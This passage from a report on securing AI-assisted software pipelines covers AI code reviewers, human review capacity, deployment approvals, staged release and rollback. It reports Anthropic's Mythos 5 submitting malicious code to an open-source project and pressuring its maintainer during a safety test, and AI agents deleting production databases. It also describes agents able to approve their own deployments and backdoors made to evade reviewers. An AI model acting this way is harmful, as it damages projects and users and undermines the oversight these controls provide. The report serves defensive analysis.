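In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, outside researchers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial code reviewer, on 31 pull requests that each contained or left open a known vulnerability. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them but identified the vulnerability in only 16 of those. It blocked the other eight because of a different problem. A developer could fix that problem and resubmit the change with the vulnerability still present.

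CodeRabbit did worst when the flaw was an omission, such as a missing check that a user owns the requested record. It blocked 9 of 14 such changes but identified the flaw in only 3. It identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the files the pull request changed. CodeQL, a conventional scanner, had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 changes but found none of the target flaws.

CodeRabbit missed 23% of the harmful changes if any block counts as a success, and 48% if it has to identify the flaw. The first figure is close to the 20% in the earlier invented example. Chen and colleagues were presenting their own reviewer, which had originally found 12 of the 31 flaws, so their comparison between the two products needs some caution. The flaws came from real projects or their histories, and nobody seems to have designed them to fool an AI reviewer. An attacker designing a flaw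 to fool one could try many versions against a commercial reviewer before submitting any.

### Whether a second AI reviewer helps

A second reviewer helps most if it notices what the first one missed. Studies of language models give reason to doubt Clinton's claim that Anthropic's review agents have no blind spots in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, share an architecture or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Better reviewers may therefore each miss fewer flaws, but a larger share of the flaws they miss may be the same.

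Those two studies did not test code review, but *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) provides similar evidence from code. It compared five models on 150 code samples. In 19 samples, no model found anything. Combining two models' findings mainly added false alarms, because the models largely found the same bugs.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a test with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Using two different models may not explain the improvement, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

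An easier source of leniency to remove is having a model review code in the same conversation where it wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models judged their own code more favourably there than in a new conversation, and that the inflated ratings went mainly to incorrect code. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve an unsafe patch written after a prompt injection. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect by itself.

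Reviewing in a new conversation is therefore a sensible minimum, and Anthropic's review agents work in separate contexts. But a new conversation doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a model may still miss its own mistakes. In the earlier calculation, this kind of overlap in what the checks miss greatly reduced the chance of catching a harmful change.

### Human reviewers and the volume of code

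Human reviewers know things about a project that a model may not, but they can read only a limited amount of code. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double its engineers' merged pull requests. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

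| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total grew so much, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before went without human review, and that people commented on about 1.7 times as many. Reviewers as a group did more work but couldn't keep up. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

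At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but point out that their measures miss undetected defects and incidents. The measures would also miss most sabotage, because developers don't undo a back door until someone finds it.

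Reviewers of AI-written code in open-source projects don't seem to filter out security flaws reliably. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-generated pull requests that drew no discussion. About 98.5% of them left the project's vulnerability count unchanged, but a change's effect on that count made no difference to whether maintainers accepted it. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a scanner on changes meant to address security. The scanner flagged 29 cases of one file-access flaw in the Codex changes that maintainers had accepted and no flaws in the ones they had rejected. Some of those alerts may have been false, but the maintainers apparently weren't using such a scanner to decide.

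These studies mostly cover accidental flaws. In July 2026, during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and pressured its maintainer, who refused the change. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off some safeguards. It found no real-world harm as a result.

One refusal can't show how often a maintainer would notice a harmful change, and the institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The criminal attacks on pipelines described earlier don't show a rate either, because most of the attackers avoided review. The October attack on LiteLLM is a partial exception, because the approval rule there worked until the attacker switched it off.

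## Deployment approval, staged release and rollback

If the tests and reviewers miss a harmful change, the pipeline builds it into an artifact. Deployment controls can still stop that artifact from running, or limit how many people it affects and for how long. At the online shop, these controls apply from when the new invoice package reaches the registry until every customer's order goes through it.

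### Who can deploy

A build job runs a lot of outside code, but a deployment job only has to fetch the finished artifact and tell the cloud provider to run it. The service account that controls production can therefore be restricted to the deployment job, where no build step can use it. TanStack lacked this kind of separation, and malicious code running during its tests could publish packages. Separating the jobs doesn't protect production if the artifact itself is harmful.

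On GitHub, a team can store deployment credentials in an environment, which is a named target such as "production". Only jobs that name the environment can get its secrets, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. The team can also restrict which branches may deploy. One setting allows only protected branches, but it allows every branch if the repository has no branch protection rules.

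A team can also require that one of up to six listed people or groups approve each deployment to an environment. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that the job can read the environment's secrets only after approval. An attacker with a stolen token that can push workflows, as in the Gheist campaign, would then also need a reviewer's approval to get the production credentials.

This control has some gaps. Unless the team changes a setting, people can approve deployments they started, and administrators can bypass the rules. In private repositories, required reviewers are available only on GitHub's Enterprise plan. An approver is more likely to notice an unplanned deployment than a subtle flaw that the code reviewer missed. If agents use a developer's login, as they did at Bashi AI, an agent may be able to approve the deployment.

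### Checking an artifact before it runs

Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages programs across a group of machines. An admission controller checks each request to start a program and can refuse it. GitHub documents a controller that checks attestations, which are signed statements about how an artifact was made, and rejects artifacts from outside the company's GitHub organisation. With this controller enforced, someone who stole the shop's deployment credential could not use it to run a program built elsewhere. But the controller has no effect until an administrator chooses which parts of the system it covers, and administrators can exempt particular images.

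Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a similar process on Borg, Google's internal system for running programs. Each service has a policy, and changing it requires a code review. When someone asks Borg to start a program under that service's identity, Borg checks the policy before issuing the certificate the program needs to reach other services, even if the person is authorised to deploy. By default, the code must come from a defined place in Google's repository through a traceable build, and its configuration must go through the same review as code.

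A policy can require several attestations. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, give the example of one that requires a build by the central pipeline, a vulnerability scan and a sign-off from the quality team. An attacker who took over the scanner would still have to get past the other two checks. This works only if the checks are independent. If one job holds all three signing keys, malicious code in that job can produce all three attestations.

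Admission checks also can't detect a harmful artifact that the right pipeline built. TanStack's malicious packages and LiteLLM's October release came from the projects' real pipelines, so a policy that checked only their origin would have accepted them.

### Releasing to a small share of users first

In a staged release, often called a canary release, the deployment system sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares its errors and speed with the old version's. The system increases that share in steps if the new version does well, and can automatically send the traffic back to the old version (a rollback) if it does badly.

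Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a minute, an invented figure. The table compares a faulty release that reaches 1% of traffic for ten minutes with one that reaches all traffic for the same time.

| Fault | Bad orders at 1% of traffic | Bad orders at full release |
|---|---|---|
| Every order fails | 100 | 10,000 |
| One order in 1,000 fails | 0.1 on average | 10 |
| Nothing fails until the end of the month | 0 | 0 |

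The staged release prevents 99% of the harm from an obvious fault. The rarer fault will probably pass this stage undetected. Only 100 orders reach the new version in those ten minutes, so the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 1% of orders going to the new version, the shop would see one failure every 100 minutes on average, and a single failed order might not look unusual.

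Ten minutes is also quick compared with some real incidents. On 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted access to Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes and that full recovery took 1 hour 58 minutes. Slow recovery matters much less when few users have the new version. At the shop, sending 1% of traffic to a faulty version for two hours would produce 1,200 bad orders, as many as a full release would produce in 72 seconds.

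Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, released its software in stages but sent many configuration changes to its whole network almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) reports that such changes caused two outages in late 2025. The first lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem. In one major service, free customers now get each change first. A team that stages an agent's code but applies the agent's configuration changes immediately would have the same gap in its release process.

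The staging mechanism can fail too. In May 2025, the checks that should have forced a gradual release of a Google configuration change did not trigger, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). The change spread quickly and disrupted Google's virtual machines for 8 hours 42 minutes. Monitoring alerted engineers 45 minutes in, but they didn't start the rollback for another 6 hours 21 minutes. The rollback took only 26 minutes. An automatic rollback could have avoided most of the delay if it had recognised the problem.

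Staged release is also optional in some organisations that have the tools for it. *Shared Clusters, Separate Accounts*, published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, describes the platform that more than a hundred teams at The New York Times use. The newspaper calls its admission policies established, but each service has to opt in to canary releases.

### What a rollback cannot undo

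The shop calculation assumes that each bad order harms only one customer. But at PocketOS, a single request deleted the production database. If the new invoice program contained a request like that, the first order to reach it could destroy every customer's records, so releasing it to 1% of traffic would give almost no protection.

A rollback restores the old program but not the data that the new one deleted. Recovering data takes a backup or help from the hosting provider. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev needed help from AWS support to restore a database with years of course data after Claude Code erased his website's production system. A rollback also can't make a leaked credential secret again, so the team still has to replace it.

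It is better to block some actions in advance. *GitOps Gone Wild*, a talk by Semaan and Mcgalliard at a CNCF conference, describes a "protected" flag for important systems. When the flag is on, the platform will not delete infrastructure or remove applications, and it turns on the cloud provider's own deletion protection. This helps against both a careless agent and a bad merge, but if an agent can propose turning the flag off, a reviewer would need to reject the proposal.

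### Flaws that stay dormant

In the table's last row, the staged release detects nothing because the new version doesn't fail until the end of the month. It passes every comparison and the shop releases it to everyone, so it fails for all customers at once. By then the staged release has finished and can no longer limit the damage.

Google had an outage of this kind in June 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes its report. On 29 May Google added code for checking customers' usage limits and released it region by region. The faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and the program containing the new code crashed in every region.

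Google had included a "red-button" to turn off the faulty part, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. But the code had no feature flag, which would have let Google turn the feature on gradually after installing it. Google said a flag would have exposed the problem in staging. The remedy is to stage both the code and the event that activates it, and Cloudflare's new system can do this for configuration.

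Staged release works if the company controls what triggers the harmful behavior. An attacker who hides a back door in a change can make it wait for a date or an unusual request, and the canary will look healthy until then. A change that copies customers' addresses to a stranger may not need to wait, because it can work from the first minute without raising the error rate. Passing a staged release is therefore much better evidence that a change isn't obviously broken than that it is safe.

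### Records of what is running

When something goes wrong, engineers need to know which change to reverse. In January 2026, GitHub added deployment records, which show where an artifact is running, to its existing records of the source and build. Teams can also use the deployment records to sort security warnings by whether the affected program is in production, according to GitHub's *Strengthen your supply chain with code-to-cloud traceability and SLSA Build Level 3* (2026).

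A record like this does not stop a bad deployment, though it can shorten the search for the cause. GitHub notes that organisations upload the records themselves or connect a service that does, so a program installed by another route may not appear. Google's system partly addresses this by checking running programs against their policies at least once a day.

### The Amazon outages

Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages in early March 2026. One lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to pay, check their accounts or see prices. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

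The press linked the outages to AI because an internal document prepared for a meeting about them named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted this reference before the meeting and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Fortune also reports that the newspaper had linked a December outage at AWS to engineers letting the company's Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon attributed that outage to user error.

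Amazon disputes the account of the March outages. It says that only one incident involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, so it may not have been the six-hour one.

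The two accounts differ partly over what counts as a cause. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if they typed every line themselves. Amazon can reasonably say that the engineer should have checked the advice, but "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description. The deleted reference, however, shows only that someone at Amazon suspected a pattern. Without the incident data, nobody outside the company can tell whether AI-assisted changes failed more often than others.

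Amazon also says its systems allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Staged release and rollback are meant to limit the impact of an error, whoever makes it. Keeping agents out of production would not have prevented this incident, because the agent's advice reached production through an engineer. A record of the deployment might not have mentioned the agent.

Reports also differ on what Amazon changed afterwards. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* says that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a wider, temporary tightening. Amazon's denial doesn't necessarily contradict that account, because the denial concerns only rules for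 engineers using AI.

### Approvals, speed and emergency bypasses

AWS advises customers to have a person approve changes twice, once after the security scans and again just before production. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* uses AWS products as examples, but some of its advice could easily reduce demand for approvals. It warns that sending every change to a person causes "consent fatigue", in which reviewers approve by reflex, and suggests lighter or automated approval for low-risk changes. The framework covers what happens after deployment in less detail, and its summary lists only monitoring and help with investigating incidents for that stage.

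CNCF's *The autonomous enterprise and the four pillars of platform control* (2026) calls manual review "strategic friction" and predicts that it will become a brief, well-informed decision. Neither publisher measures how much approvals slow teams down or how many bad deployments they stop.

Requiring a person to approve every release could take considerable time. Cloudflare's deployment process for one service ran more than 50 times in a week. If each run needed a six-minute approval, somebody would spend more than five hours a week approving releases of that service alone, and each release would wait until that person was free. A team might respond by combining many changes into one release, which makes it harder to work out which change caused a fault.

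Delay matters most during an outage, when engineers may need to run a fix before anyone can review it. Google therefore lets developers override its admission check in an emergency. They must give a reason, and the system saves a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. On GitHub, an administrator can force a waiting deployment through after writing a comment, unless the team has disabled this.

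Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it, and only a handful of people had emergency access. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. Wider emergency access should shorten outages, but it also gives an attacker with a stolen account more ways to bypass the usual controls.

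Very little is known about how often people use these bypasses. Google calls its override a last resort but doesn't say how often developers use it, and GitHub and Cloudflare give no counts either. The closest figure is the 17 merges without prior approval at Bashi AI, mostly under its emergency procedure. Those weren't deployments, and one tiny company is weak evidence about other organisations. But the case shows how quickly an emergency procedure can become routine when agents can use it. Teams that log each bypass can count their own, and a rising count would be good evidence that the normal process has become too slow.
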